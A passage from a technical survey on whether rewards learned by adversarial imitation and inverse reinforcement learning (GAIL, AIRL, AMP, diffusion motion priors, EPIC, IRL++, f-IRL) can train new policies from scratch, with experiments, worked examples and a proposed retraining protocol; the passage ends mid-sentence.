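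Without the length input, freezing the discriminator lowered performance by only about one percentage point. The frozen version also beat a simpler reward, the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, which reached 73.8% when training started from the fine-tuned model. So a discriminator frozen early can be a good reward if its inputs leave the policy little to exploit. Removing length is harder with Chi and colleagues' discriminator, which reads the whole text and has no separate length input.

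The one-point differences could easily be due to chance, because the reported uncertainty covers only the choice of test prompts, not variation between training runs. The 28-point gap is much harder to attribute to chance. Any preference the judge had for long answers would have helped the frozen version, so it wouldn't explain the gap either.

A frozen discriminator can also choose between answers without further training. Wiliński and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, another open model, write 16 answers to each prompt, then used a discriminator fitted to that model's answers to pick one. The judge preferred the chosen answer to a random one from the same set 58.2% of the time. The gain is small, but this method leaves much less room for exploitation than training does, because it can't produce an answer longer than the model already writes.

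### What retraining would mean for a language model

Both comparisons froze the discriminator early, so they don't show how well a fresh model would do if trained against the final one. By the end of Wiliński and colleagues' best run, the updated discriminator could barely separate the policy's answers from the expert's, ranking the expert's answer higher in about 54% of pairs. Theory predicts that a discriminator's scores will flatten like this as the policy comes close to matching the expert, and this discriminator would be a good candidate for freezing at the end of training. It might still hold useful information about early mistakes, because each update gave half the weight to the original training data.

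Wiliński and colleagues describe a related 2024 experiment by Joselowitz and colleagues, who inferred rewards from language models already trained with human feedback, then used those rewards to fine-tune other policies. This is closer to retraining, but the rewards came from a maximum-margin method rather than a discriminator.

Retraining from random parameters is rarely practical for language models. A randomly initialised model produces strings of unrelated tokens, so it would have to learn the language from a reward fitted only to fluent answers. A realistic test would start from the same pretrained model as the original loop.

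The result then has to be compared with that starting model's score. Wiliński and colleagues' training objective, like many others, subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model. If the reference is the starting model and the frozen reward is completely flat, the best policy is the starting model itself. Retraining the fine-tuned model on such a reward would leave its win rate at a respectable-looking 79%, even though the model would have learned nothing from the reward. On a robot, a random policy trained on the same flat reward would keep flailing, so the failure would be obvious.

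### Reusing a finished discriminator on a humanoid

In character animation and humanoid robotics, the discriminator usually supplies only part of the reward. A hand-written task reward scores the outcome, such as reaching a goal, and the discriminator scores how closely the movement resembles recorded human motion. The standard method of this kind is adversarial motion priors (AMP).

Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *SMP* that, with few exceptions, each new policy needs its own discriminator trained alongside it, so developers have to keep the human motion data indefinitely. A reusable discriminator would avoid this problem.

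Cheng and colleagues tested whether AMP's discriminator could be reused. They trained a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 powered joints, on two tasks: walking to a goal, and following commands for speed, travel direction and facing direction. They then froze the final discriminator from each task and used it to train a new policy on the other task.

The scores below measure how far the robot's movements are from human motion. Each score is a Fréchet distance, which compares the means and spreads of two sets of motion data, divided by the Fréchet distance between two separate parts of the human data. A score of 1 would mean that the robot's movements are as close to the human data as those two parts are to each other. SMP and FMP are policy-free rewards, explained below.

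| Motion reward | Goal reaching | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| None (task reward only) | 233 ± 39 | 193 ± 14 |
| AMP, updated with the policy | 1.91 ± 0.69 | 2.24 ± 0.12 |
| AMP, frozen from the other task | 316 ± 207 | 253 ± 115 |
| SMP, frozen | 5.84 ± 0.83 | 4.11 ± 0.19 |
| FMP, frozen | 5.42 ± 0.50 | 4.04 ± 0.16 |

The in-loop AMP policies matched the human motion data most closely, but freezing their discriminators made the distance from that data more than 100 times larger. All the policies completed their tasks about equally well, so task success alone would not have revealed the failure.

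Cheng and colleagues note that training with the frozen discriminators did even worse than training with no motion reward. The difference could be due to chance, since each condition had only three runs and the results varied widely. A safer reading is that the frozen discriminators gave no useful guidance about movement.

A completely flat discriminator would produce roughly this result. AMP trains the discriminator's output D towards 1 on human motion and −1 on the policy's motion, and the motion reward is

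max(0, 1 − (D − 1)²/4)

When the two kinds of motion match, the discriminator's best output is D = 0 everywhere, which gives a constant motion reward of 0.75. In this experiment, the total reward was the task reward times (0.1 + 0.9 × motion reward), times a factor for smooth actions. A constant motion reward of 0.75 therefore multiplies the rest of the reward by 0.775, which doesn't change which policy is best, so the robot would move as if it had no motion reward. But the same scores could come from a discriminator that the new policies exploited, and the distances alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

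The experiment changed the task as well as the policy. The discriminator received only 0.2-second windows of movement, not the commands, so the change of task could affect it only through the movements each task requires. Those movements do differ, since steering sometimes requires standing still or facing away from the direction of travel. Retraining a policy on the final discriminator from the same task would show how much of the failure comes from freezing alone.

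### How much a discriminator's reward can vary

In *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) used AMP to train a simulated humanoid to walk, stopped updating the policy at various points, and continued to train the discriminator. This is the reverse of freezing the discriminator, because the policy stays fixed while the reward changes.

In one test, policy training was stopped after 2, 5 or 10 million samples of experience. The rewards for each fixed policy's movements varied widely between runs, though less so for policies with more training. This variation may point to a flaw in the reward, but even a perfect reward would vary somewhat if the policy walked better in some runs than in others.

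Another test scored human motion with increasing amounts of random distortion. The average score fell as the distortion grew, as it should with a good reward, but the scores at any given level of distortion varied a great deal relative to their average. A new policy, whose early movements are far from human, would get a very noisy signal from such a reward.

The third test shows that the reward can become uninformative when the discriminator separates human from simulated motion perfectly, as well as when it outputs D = 1/2 everywhere. Diwan and colleagues stopped training the policy after 0.5, 2 or 5 million samples and retrained the discriminator against it. Within 75 updates, the discriminator reached perfect separation, and its output on the policy's movements fell to almost zero. The reward was then nearly constant across those movements, although the policy was still far from matching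 the expert. These policies were early in training, since full training for walking took 60 million samples. But a small, consistent difference in movement may be enough for perfect separation even late in training.

The final frozen reward may therefore depend heavily on when the loop stops and how many updates the discriminator gets in each round. Testing several checkpoints from the same loop would show how much it does.

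### Keeping the new policy within familiar movements

In *ASE*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2022) reused a finished discriminator with apparent success by restricting what the new policy could do. They first trained a low-level policy to imitate about 30 minutes of human motion, including walking, running and fighting with a sword and shield. This policy converts a code that selects a skill into joint movements 30 times a second.

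For each new task, they trained a high-level policy that only chose the skill code, 6 times a second. The low-level policy and the discriminator stayed frozen. The discriminator was used to discourage the high-level policy from switching skills so fast that the character jittered.

Peng and colleagues froze the discriminator after its joint training with the low-level policy had finished, then trained only a new high-level policy. They acknowledge that policies trained on a fixed discriminator often exploit its quirks, as earlier work had found, but report that the low-level policy restricted the character's movements enough to largely eliminate this problem. Even a high-level policy with random parameters produces movements the low-level policy has already learned, so the discriminator rarely has to score the erratic movements of an untrained character.

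It is hard to tell how much the discriminator contributed, because the low-level policy already makes most movements look natural and a flat discriminator would do no harm in this arrangement. The restriction also limited task return. Policies trained from scratch earned a higher return on four of the five tasks, including 0.67 against 0.45 for moving to a target location, though they often did so with unnatural movements that the restricted policy couldn't produce.

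### Rewards from frozen models of human motion

SMP (score-matching motion priors) replaces the discriminator with a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators. Training adds random noise to short stretches of human motion, and the model learns to predict the noise that was added. It can do this well only by learning what human motion looks like. Mu and colleagues then freeze the model and use it to score a policy:

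1. Take the policy's most recent movements, x.
2. Add known random noise ε, separately at three noise levels.
3. Run the model on each noisy version to get its prediction of the noise, ε̂.
4. Give a high reward if the predictions are accurate.

The reward is

r = exp(−(w/3) · Σ ‖ε̂ − ε‖²/μ)

where the sum runs over the three noise levels, μ is the average error so far at each level, and w sets how sharply the reward falls.

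A simplified case shows why prediction error measures unnatural movement. Suppose the people in the data always stand perfectly upright, and the policy leans by x degrees. At a noise level that mixes motion and noise equally, the model receives (x + ε)/√2. Every example it trained on was upright, so the ideal prediction treats the whole deviation as noise, giving ε̂ = x + ε. The squared error is then x². With a single noise level, w = 1 and μ = 100, the reward is 0.02 for a lean of 20 degrees, 0.37 for 10 degrees and 0.78 for 5 degrees. The reward therefore rises as the policy straightens up, even though the model was trained only on upright motion.

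Real motion data are much more complicated, and a model can be inaccurate on inputs far from its training data. Mu and colleagues argue that the added noise helps because it spreads the training examples over a much wider range of movements than the recordings contain.

FMP (flow-matching motion prior) constructs a corrected version of the robot's movement. It mixes the policy's last 0.2 seconds of motion with noise, then uses a frozen generative model to remove the noise in four small steps. The result resembles the robot's original motion but is closer to human motion. The reward increases as the difference between the original and corrected motions gets smaller.

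SMP's single prediction corresponds to an average of all the human movements that fit the noisy version. In tennis, this could be a blend of a forehand and a backhand. FMP instead takes successive steps that lead to one particular movement. This difference mattered little in the goal-reaching and steering comparison, where both frozen rewards kept the robot close to human motion. The co-trained AMP discriminator did somewhat better but had to be retrained for each task.

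Cheng and colleagues' tennis experiment used a separate motion model trained on 500 strokes. The models and the AMP discriminator also received the planned contact point, the direction of the shot and the time until contact:

| Motion reward | Balls hit | Distance from human motion |
|---|---|---|
| AMP, updated with the policy | 59% | 5.6 |
| SMP, frozen | 80% | 17.9 |
| FMP, frozen | 81% | 14.5 |

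The frozen rewards led to more hits, while AMP again kept the movement closest to the human data. Without the information about the shot, none of the three methods hit more than 7% of balls. A reward for natural movement alone doesn't teach the robot when to swing. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control*, a 2026 follow-up, addresses a similar problem for SMP by keeping the original diffusion model frozen and training an added component on the human motions most relevant to the situation.

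NEAR, Diwan and colleagues' own method, is also a policy-free reward. It trains a network on human motion with 50 different amounts of added noise, and the network's output is higher for movements closer to the data. The table compares it with co-trained AMP, using the average error in body position in metres over five runs:

| Motion | Recordings | NEAR | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
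| Running | 26 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Mummy walk | 1 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

NEAR roughly matches AMP on walking and running but does worse when only one recording is available. Diwan and colleagues suggest that modelling the whole range of human motion takes more data than telling two sets of movements apart, which is all a discriminator has to do.

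The rewards in these methods still depend partly on the policy. NEAR starts with the noisiest version of its reward and switches to more precise ones as the policy improves. SMP divides its errors by a running average from the policy's own movements. FMP does the same but fixes the average after the first 50 million samples, early in training. These adjustments change how sharply the reward responds, but not the underlying model of human motion. A new policy can therefore restart the adjustments, whereas the earlier versions of a finished discriminator are hard to recover unless someone saved them.

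A frozen model can still be unreliable in states its training data doesn't cover. In a box-carrying task, Cheng and colleagues ended an episode whenever the robot's posture or the box's position left the range of the human data, because the model's corrections are not meaningful there.

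## When retraining fails, is the reward or the optimiser at fault?

If a retrained policy has a low true return, the learned reward may favour bad behaviour, or the reinforcement-learning algorithm (the optimiser) may have failed to find the good behaviour that the reward favours. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) object to retraining as a test in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, partly because it can't distinguish these two causes. The objection holds if researchers look only at the true return. Scoring the policies on the frozen learned reward as well takes almost no extra work and often shows which cause is responsible.

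### Scoring both policies on the frozen reward

Suppose the in-loop policy has a true return of 95 and, under the final reward, a learned return of 50. Here are three possible retrained policies with the same poor true return:

| Policy | Learned return | True return | What the scores imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-loop | 50 | 95 | |
| Retrained | 70 | 20 | The reward ranks a bad policy above a good one |
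| Retrained | 15 | 20 | The optimiser failed |
| Retrained | 50 | 20 | The reward doesn't separate the two policies |

If the retrained policy has a learned return of 70, it has outscored the in-loop policy on the learned reward, so the reward is at fault. The Atari exploits were failures of this kind. Even so, the policy that maximises the learned reward isn't necessarily bad. A stronger optimiser might find a policy with a learned return of 90 and a true return of 98.

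If the retrained policy gets a learned return of only 15 when the in-loop policy gets 50, the optimiser has failed, because a higher return was possible. The reward may or may not be at fault too. The policy that maximises it might be the in-loop one, or a terrible one with a learned return of 200 that neither training run found.

A flat discriminator would produce a tie at 50. Scoring an untrained policy shows how far the flatness extends. If that policy also gets about 50, the reward probably contains little information about the task. If it gets −300, the reward penalises the worst early behaviour but stops helping well before the policy reaches expert performance.

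The same check would help with the humanoid experiment by Cheng and colleagues, where frozen discriminators gave no useful guidance. A motion reward stuck near 0.75 would suggest that the discriminator was flat, while one near the maximum of 1 would suggest that the policy was exploiting it.

The comparison needs some care:

- The in-loop policy's learned return has to come from the final reward. The training log mixes scores from many versions of the reward.
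- Both policies should start from the same states, because shaping adds a different constant for each start state.
- If training included an entropy bonus, both scores should include it too. Otherwise a policy that gave up some reward for the bonus will look badly optimised.

### Rewards that work, but slowly

Sapora and colleagues call retraining effective if it eventually produces a policy about as good as the expert, and efficient if it does so with few interactions. A reward can allow effective but inefficient retraining. In the point-navigation task, for example, retraining on AIRL's reward from new starting positions took 15 million steps instead of 5 million.

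One cause of failed retraining is hard exploration. Suppose a car has to choose correctly at 10 forks in a row, with two roads at each, and gets a reward only on arrival. A random policy arrives once in 1,024 trips. With 20 forks it arrives about once in a million, and until it arrives it has no reward to learn from.

Shaping can also reward moves in the wrong direction. If the potential is the remaining distance rather than its negative, the car loses 1 for each kilometre it gets closer, and a correction at the last step cancels the net loss. The best route stays the same, but an algorithm that gives more weight to immediate rewards may first learn to drive away from the destination.

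Szot and colleagues show that retraining can fail even when the reward specifies the right objective. They trained new policies on two hand-written rewards in a version of their point task with an obstacle in the way. Rewarding the policy only for reaching the goal didn't get it any closer to the goal. Rewarding each reduction in distance worked, and did better than the reward BC-IRL had learned.

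The same task shows how a training budget can obscure the cause of a failure. BC-IRL's in-loop policy ended at a squared distance of 0.08 from the goal, while policies retrained from the same starting positions averaged 0.62, with a standard error of 0.60. But learning the reward took 15 million steps, and the new policies trained for only 5 million, so some or all of the gap might close with more training.

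A graph of learned return during training helps to distinguish a policy that is learning slowly from one that is stuck. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, more training is the obvious next step. A long plateau, like those Sapora and colleagues saw, is harder to interpret, because the policy may be unable to improve further or may need a lucky discovery to do so.

### Passing for the wrong reason

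Retraining can also make a useless reward look good. For example, GAIL's always-positive reward favours long episodes whatever the discriminator has learned. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* by training a Hopper policy with an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 everywhere. Without using any demonstrations, the policy scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's return, and outperformed behavioural cloning.

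Hopper's true reward includes 1 point for every step the robot stays upright, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. A robot that stood still would therefore score about 1,000 too.

The same bias does harm when the task is to finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with a start, a middle state and a goal that ends the episode. Suppose the expert goes straight to the goal, while the learner goes back to the start once before finishing. The best discriminator then gives a reward of 0.69 for moving from the start to the middle, 1.10 for reaching the goal and 0 for going back. With γ = 0.99, the direct route has a learned return of 1.78, while going back once gives 2.44. A new policy trained on this frozen reward could get a return of 34.8 by going back and forth forever.

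A constant-reward control measures how much of a retrained score comes from episode length. The researcher trains another policy from scratch on a reward that is the same at every step, such as the frozen reward's average over the in-loop policy's behaviour. Suppose training on the true reward gives a score of 3,000, the constant gives 1,000 and the learned reward gives 1,400. The learned reward has closed only 20% of the gap between the constant and the true reward, even though its score is 47% of the true reward's.

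Kostrikov and colleagues remove the bias by adding a state that the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves. The discriminator learns a reward for this state too. If the reward is a constant 0.69 in every state, including this one, every policy gets a return of about 69, however soon the robot falls. Anyone who freezes such a reward has to keep its value for the extra state, or the bias comes back.

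A less obvious false pass can come from the reward network's input. Michaud and colleagues found that a reward fitted to the Atari game Seaquest responded mainly to the score displayed on the screen. Such a reward could train a good player while encoding little else about the game. Removing the score display made the reward's output much noisier, but a policy trained on this noisier reward still did fairly well.

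### A retraining protocol

These problems suggest a fuller test than training one new policy:

1. Learn several rewards in separate runs of the loop, and train at least two new policies on each.
2. Train policies on the true reward with the same algorithm and budget, as a ceiling.
3. Train policies on a constant reward, as a floor.
4. Give the new policies at least as many steps as the loop used, and plot both returns throughout.
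5. Repeat the retraining with a second algorithm.
6. Continue training the in-loop policy on the frozen reward, and compare it with the new policies.

Adding learned rewards usually improves the estimate of a method's average return more than adding policies per reward. Suppose true returns vary with a standard deviation of 20 between learned rewards, and 10 between policies trained on the same reward. Ten policies trained on one reward estimate the method's average with a standard error of about 20. Training two policies on each of five rewards cuts this to 9.5, and training only one on each gives 10. The second policy per reward mainly helps separate bad rewards from unlucky training, which McKinney and colleagues do with nested runs.

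The score from training on the true reward matters as a ceiling because some tasks are hard for the optimiser under any reward. If that score is only 40, a score of 30 from retraining on the learned reward is respectable.

A fixed training budget makes methods comparable, but it can miss policies that succeed only with more training and policies that later get worse, as the insulin policy did. Plotting the whole training curve shows both.

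The same reward might fail with PPO and pass with SAC on the same budget. Orsini and colleagues found that PPO needed far more interactions than SAC and the two other algorithms they tested that reuse old data. They also found that normalising the inputs (rescaling each to a standard range) often mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

Normalisation can cause a subtle mistake in retraining. If the inputs to the frozen reward network are scaled using the current policy's data, training a new policy changes the scaling and therefore the network's outputs. The scaling has to be frozen along with the network.

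### Warm and random starts

A warm start continues training the policy that was trained alongside the reward, while a random start trains a new policy from scratch. If the new policy's return under the learned reward is only 15 and the reward has not yet been judged, comparing the two starts can help show whether the reward or the optimiser is at fault.

If the warm-started policy's learned return rises from 50 to 80 while its true return falls from 95 to 30, the reward is at fault, even though the policy trained from scratch never learned enough to expose the problem. If both returns fall, the optimiser has damaged a good policy. If both stay the same, the reward may favour the in-loop policy, but it may also be flat, so a warm start alone can't show that a reward is good.

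Szot and colleagues compared the two on the Fetch arm, using goals outside the region covered by the demonstrations. These are the success rates with AIRL's reward:

| Side of goal cube | Old policy, no further training | Old policy, trained further | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 74% | 5% | 100% |
| 40 cm | 58% | 17% | 91% |
| 55 cm | 42% | 21% | 32% |

At 25 cm, a policy that had been succeeding three times out of four almost stopped working after further training, but a new policy trained on the same reward reached every goal. Testing only the warm start would have made the reward look terrible. With BC-IRL's reward, warm and random starts gave almost the same results, from 100% at 25 cm to 76% and 78% at 55 cm.

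Szot and colleagues don't explain AIRL's collapse. One possible cause is the critic, the network that estimates future reward and guides the policy's updates. Orsini and colleagues pretrained policies by behavioural cloning and found that they usually deteriorated quickly once adversarial training began. They blame the untrained critic and discriminator. If the critic was the problem here too, training it for a while with the policy fixed might prevent the collapse. Learned returns would also help explain the collapse, because they would show whether the policy was getting better or worse at what the reward favours.

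### What the protocol costs

The main test takes 20 training runs, since each of the two algorithms trains two policies on each of the five rewards. Two ceiling runs and two constant-reward runs per algorithm add 8, and one warm-started run per reward adds 5, for a total of 33.

Gleave and colleagues trained their PPO policies for 1 million steps each, which took about 16 minutes per policy in a simple simulated task. At that rate, the 33 runs take 33 million steps and about nine hours on one workstation. Evaluating the five in-loop policies over 100 episodes of 1,000 steps takes 0.5 million steps. Including its own evaluations, the retraining protocol takes about 70 times as many steps.

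The whole study grows by less than this because the loop has to run either way. If each of the five loops also takes 1 million steps, the total rises nearly eightfold, from 5.5 million to about 42 million steps. A reduced version, with one policy per reward, one algorithm and a single run for each control, needs seven training runs.

Even seven may be too many on real hardware. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that testing experimental policies is often unacceptable in driving or healthcare.

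### Can a reward distance replace retraining?

Gleave and colleagues proposed comparing the learned reward with the true one directly, without training a policy. Their measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), has two steps. The first removes any potential-based shaping by replacing each reward R with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

The capital letters denote states and actions drawn independently at random. If shaping has added γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, the averages contain the same terms with the opposite sign, so all the Φ terms cancel.

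The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is

√((1 − ρ)/2)

This is 0 for rewards that differ only in shaping and positive scale, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards, and 1 for exact opposites.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on the point-mass maze from the AIRL paper. They learned rewards in four ways, including regression, which fits the reward directly to true-reward values. They also wrote a decoy called Mirage, which equals the true reward except for a spot behind the wall that pays more than the goal. They trained nine new policies on each reward:

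| Reward | EPIC, random data | EPIC, mixed data | In-loop return | Retrained, same maze | Retrained, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.04 | 0.03 | – | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.07 | 0.06 | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.78 | 0.89 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
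| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The AIRL rows show a much clearer retraining failure than AIRL's HalfCheetah result, because here the in-loop policies were about as good as policies trained on the true reward. PPO solved the maze with the true reward, so the task wasn't too hard for it. Retraining failed even though Gleave and colleagues had picked the best of five AIRL runs. They attribute the failure to rewards that are reasonable on the transitions the in-loop policy makes, but not on those a new policy makes. The experiment doesn't include learned returns, though, so poor shaping could still account for part of the failure.

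The state-only result also conflicts with the AIRL paper, where a policy retrained on the same kind of reward scored −8.82 in the changed maze, almost as good as one trained on the true reward. Gleave and colleagues used a different implementation and trained with PPO instead of TRPO.

EPIC separated the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones and ranked all four in the same order as retraining in the original maze. But four rewards, two very good and two very bad, make an easy test. Mirage is a harder one, and it shows that EPIC also depends on data coverage. When the transitions came from a random policy, which rarely reaches the decoy, Mirage had the lowest EPIC distance of all, yet policies trained on it failed. Mixing in an expert's actions extended the data around the wall and raised the distance to 0.40.

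A quick version of EPIC compared five rewards in 17 seconds, whereas Gleave and colleagues estimate that training three policies per reward would take over four hours. EPIC can also detect errors that retraining in one environment misses. In a small grid, two of their rewards lead to the same path beside a cliff if the agent never slips. On a slippery floor, one of them leads to a detour instead. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, while retraining on the non-slippery floor would show no difference.

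The theoretical guarantee is weak at the distances AIRL produced. Gleave and colleagues prove that, for optimal policies,

regret ≤ 16K · ‖R‖ · (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

Here regret is the true return lost by optimising the learned reward, ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward, and K is at least 1 and grows as coverage gets worse. If the true reward is always 1 or −1, regret can't exceed 2/(1 − γ), and the bound is looser than this limit once the distance passes 0.125, even with K = 1.

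Later papers found further problems with EPIC. It samples the states before and after a transition independently, so many of its transitions are impossible. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward was not trained on anything like this, so its output for such transitions is more or less arbitrary. Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the environment to keep transitions close to realistic ones. It predicted policy performance better than EPIC in simulated navigation and robot-arm tasks.

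Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, show how few transitions are realistic. A 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 pairs of start and end states, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 transitions. Their reward distance adds further averages to cope with the missing transitions.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) argues that EPIC's guarantee can be uninformative. The bound scales with the size of the reward, which can be huge even when the best and worst policies have nearly equal returns. If those returns differ by only 1, a guarantee of losing at most 50 is useless. The paper also proves that EPIC can give a positive distance between rewards that rank all policies identically in every environment.

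Their STARC distances instead remove shaping with a value function, the expected future reward from each state under some fixed policy. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.86 for a STARC distance and 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. In a continuous task, though, they estimated the distance between a reward and a shaped copy as 0.90 instead of 0. Their estimates still ranked the tested rewards in the expected order. Nyanhongo and colleagues add that estimating value functions requires much of the computation that reward distances were meant to avoid.

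All of these distances require a true reward, so they are mostly limited to benchmarks. When a true reward is available, EPIC is useful for screening many rewards, or many checkpoints of one reward, before retraining on the best. But EPIC ignores shaping by design, so it can't detect a reward that is correct but very slow to train on. It gives a distance of 0 between an easy reward and a shaped copy on which a new policy may never start learning.

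## What makes a learned reward retrainable?

A learned reward is more likely to work for training a new policy from scratch if the training loop keeps exposing it to unskilled behaviour, and if it doesn't just measure how the current policy differs from the expert. Occasionally restarting the policy trained alongside the reward from random parameters may be the most effective low-overhead remedy so far, although the evidence comes from one ablation on one simulated robot.

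### Keeping old behaviour in the data

Forgetting comes from training the discriminator on recent behaviour, so the obvious fix is to store older samples and keep labelling them as the learner's. AIRL does this for only the last 20 iterations. In a loop of 1,000 rounds, the final reward update would use nothing from before round 980, long after the car had stopped swerving. Fu and colleagues say only that this window "somewhat" reduces forgetting, and they don't compare AIRL with and without it. Sapora and colleagues instead keep every trajectory since the start of training.

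Old samples also help keep the reward from becoming flat. In the earlier driving example, the expert keeps its lane, brakes and swerves with probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and the reward falls to zero for all three actions once the learner matches it. Suppose half the learner's data comes from early in training, when it swerved 80% of the time and kept its lane and braked 10% of the time each. The best discriminator between the expert and this mixture gives rewards of 0.60 for keeping the lane, −1.70 for braking and −3.70 for swerving. A new policy trained on these rewards would learn not to swerve. Even if early behaviour makes up only 1% of the data, swerving still gets a reward of −0.58.

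Storing samples takes memory but no extra interaction with the environment. However, it makes the reward respond slowly to a new mistake, because after 1,000 rounds with equal weights, the newest behaviour is only 0.1% of the learner's data.

AIRL's formula assumes that the learner's samples come from the current policy, so with the half-and-half mixture, the score f for swerving would settle at −8.31 instead of −4.61. A new policy would then swerve even less than the expert, which is harmless here but no longer an exact match.

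### Restarting policies inside the loop

IRL++, the modified GAIL-style method of Sapora and colleagues, combines a full history with two remedies for missing coverage: several policies trained in parallel, and random restarts. It works like this:

1. Create five policies and five reward networks, and pair them up.
2. Let each policy act, and add its trajectories to the stored history.
3. Update each network to lower its average score on its own policy's history and raise its average score on the expert's trajectories. Penalties keep the network's output from becoming too large or too steep.
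4. Average the five networks' scores, and take a small PPO step on each policy using this average as the reward.
5. Occasionally replace a policy with a randomly initialised one. The probability of a restart falls linearly during training.
6. After the last round, freeze the average of the five networks.

(The printed pseudocode trains the policy on the negative of these scores, which would push it away from the expert, so one of its signs must be a slip.)

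The five policies make different mistakes, so their networks train on different states. If one network overrates a state that its policy never visits, the other four can pull the average down. McKinney and colleagues' grid experiment showed a similar benefit from averaging reward networks, but all of its networks learned from one policy's behaviour.

A restart begins training a new policy from scratch on the current reward. If the reward no longer penalizes swerving, the new policy will swerve, and the next updates will correct the reward. This resembles a dual method, in which the loop solves for a policy at every reward. Sapora and colleagues describe the falling restart probability as a gradual move from dual to primal training. Early restarts improve coverage, and making them rarer later gives the final policies time to match the expert.

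An appendix tests these components on Ant. The scores are correlations between the learned and true rewards on states the learner visits at the end of the loop:

| Version | One policy | Five policies |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Baseline with size penalty | −0.06 | 0.27 |
| Baseline with full history | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Baseline with restarts | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Full method | 0.41 | 0.67 |
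| Full method without size penalty | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Full method without history | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Full method without restarts | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Restarts matter most. With five policies, adding restarts to the baseline achieves nearly all of the full method's correlation, and the remaining difference of 0.04 is only slightly larger than its standard error. The one-policy versions also used five discriminators, so the gain from using five policies seems to come from more varied behaviour, not just from averaging more networks.

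The effects of the components don't simply add up. The full method without restarts still has the history and the size penalty, but it scores 0.25, while the baseline with only history added scores 0.43.

These correlations measure retrainability only indirectly. Restarts might also raise them by widening the range of states the learner visits, since a correlation is easier to detect when the true reward varies more. Sapora and colleagues report retraining results for IRL++ as a whole, but not for each component. Even with all the changes, retraining was slow on Walker and Ant.

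Sapora and colleagues say that the changes need little extra interaction. This is plausible for the history and occasional restarts, but five policies need about five times as much experience as one if each trains for as long.

### Separating the reward from the discriminator

A history and restarts improve the data, but the reward is still a classifier's output. In f-IRL, Ni and colleagues instead train a separate reward network r_θ and use the discriminator only to work out how to update it.

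Each round has four steps:

1. Train the policy on the current reward with an entropy bonus, and collect its trajectories.
2. Train a discriminator D to separate the expert's states from the policy's. The ratio D/(1 − D) then estimates u = ρ_E/ρ_θ, where ρ_E(s) and ρ_θ(s) are how often the expert and the policy visit state s.
3. Use these ratios to calculate how the reward's parameters θ affect the divergence between the two sets of visits.
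4. Change θ slightly to reduce the divergence.

Step 3 uses the gradient

∇L = (1/αT) · cov( Σ h(u(s_t)), Σ ∇r_θ(s_t) )

The covariance is taken over the policy's trajectories, the sums run over the T steps of each trajectory, and α is the weight of the entropy bonus. The function h depends on the chosen divergence, and for the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence it is h(u) = −u. Gradient descent raises the reward on trajectories through states that the expert visits more often than the policy does.

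Suppose an expert takes the river road on 80% of days and the motorway on the rest. Both roads start with a reward of 0, so the best policy with an entropy bonus of weight 1 takes each road half the time. The expert's frequency divided by the policy's is 1.6 for the river road and 0.4 for the motorway. The gradient is −0.3 for the river road's reward and +0.3 for the motorway's, so a gradient descent step of size 1 changes the rewards to 0.3 and −0.3. The best policy now takes the river road on 65% of days.

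The updates continue until the rewards differ by 1.39. The best policy then takes the river road on exactly 80% of days, so both ratios are 1. This makes h constant, so its covariance with anything is zero and the updates stop. The discriminator now outputs 1/2 everywhere, which in f-IRL means that the reward needs no further change. GAIL's discriminator also ends at 1/2 everywhere, but GAIL uses that flat output as the reward. In f-IRL the reward difference of 1.39 remains, and a new policy trained on it with the same entropy bonus would match the expert.

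The derivation assumes that step 1 finds the optimal policy, but in practice the loop stops well short of that. The gradient also gives little guidance when the policy is far from the expert, because few of the policy's trajectories pass through the expert's states. Ni and colleagues therefore calculate the gradient over an equal mixture of policy and expert trajectories, which biases it until the policy matches the expert.

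Even with these approximations, f-IRL's rewards passed the retraining test in the original environment. They still had the coverage problem, which appeared in the point task with new starting positions.

### Rewards fitted to the expert alone

Another way to make the reward independent of the policy is to leave the policy's behaviour out of the reward's training data, as the frozen motion models SMP and NEAR largely do. Ni and colleagues cite random expert distillation, a 2019 method that estimates the region where the expert's data lie (their support) and derives a fixed reward from it. Because this kind of reward doesn't change during policy training, it can't stop penalising the behaviour of earlier policies or become constant as the learner improves.

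SR-Reward, from Azad and colleagues, is based on the successor representation, a prediction of what will follow a given state and action. It describes each state-action pair with a list of features φ(s, a), then learns their discounted total along the expert's path:

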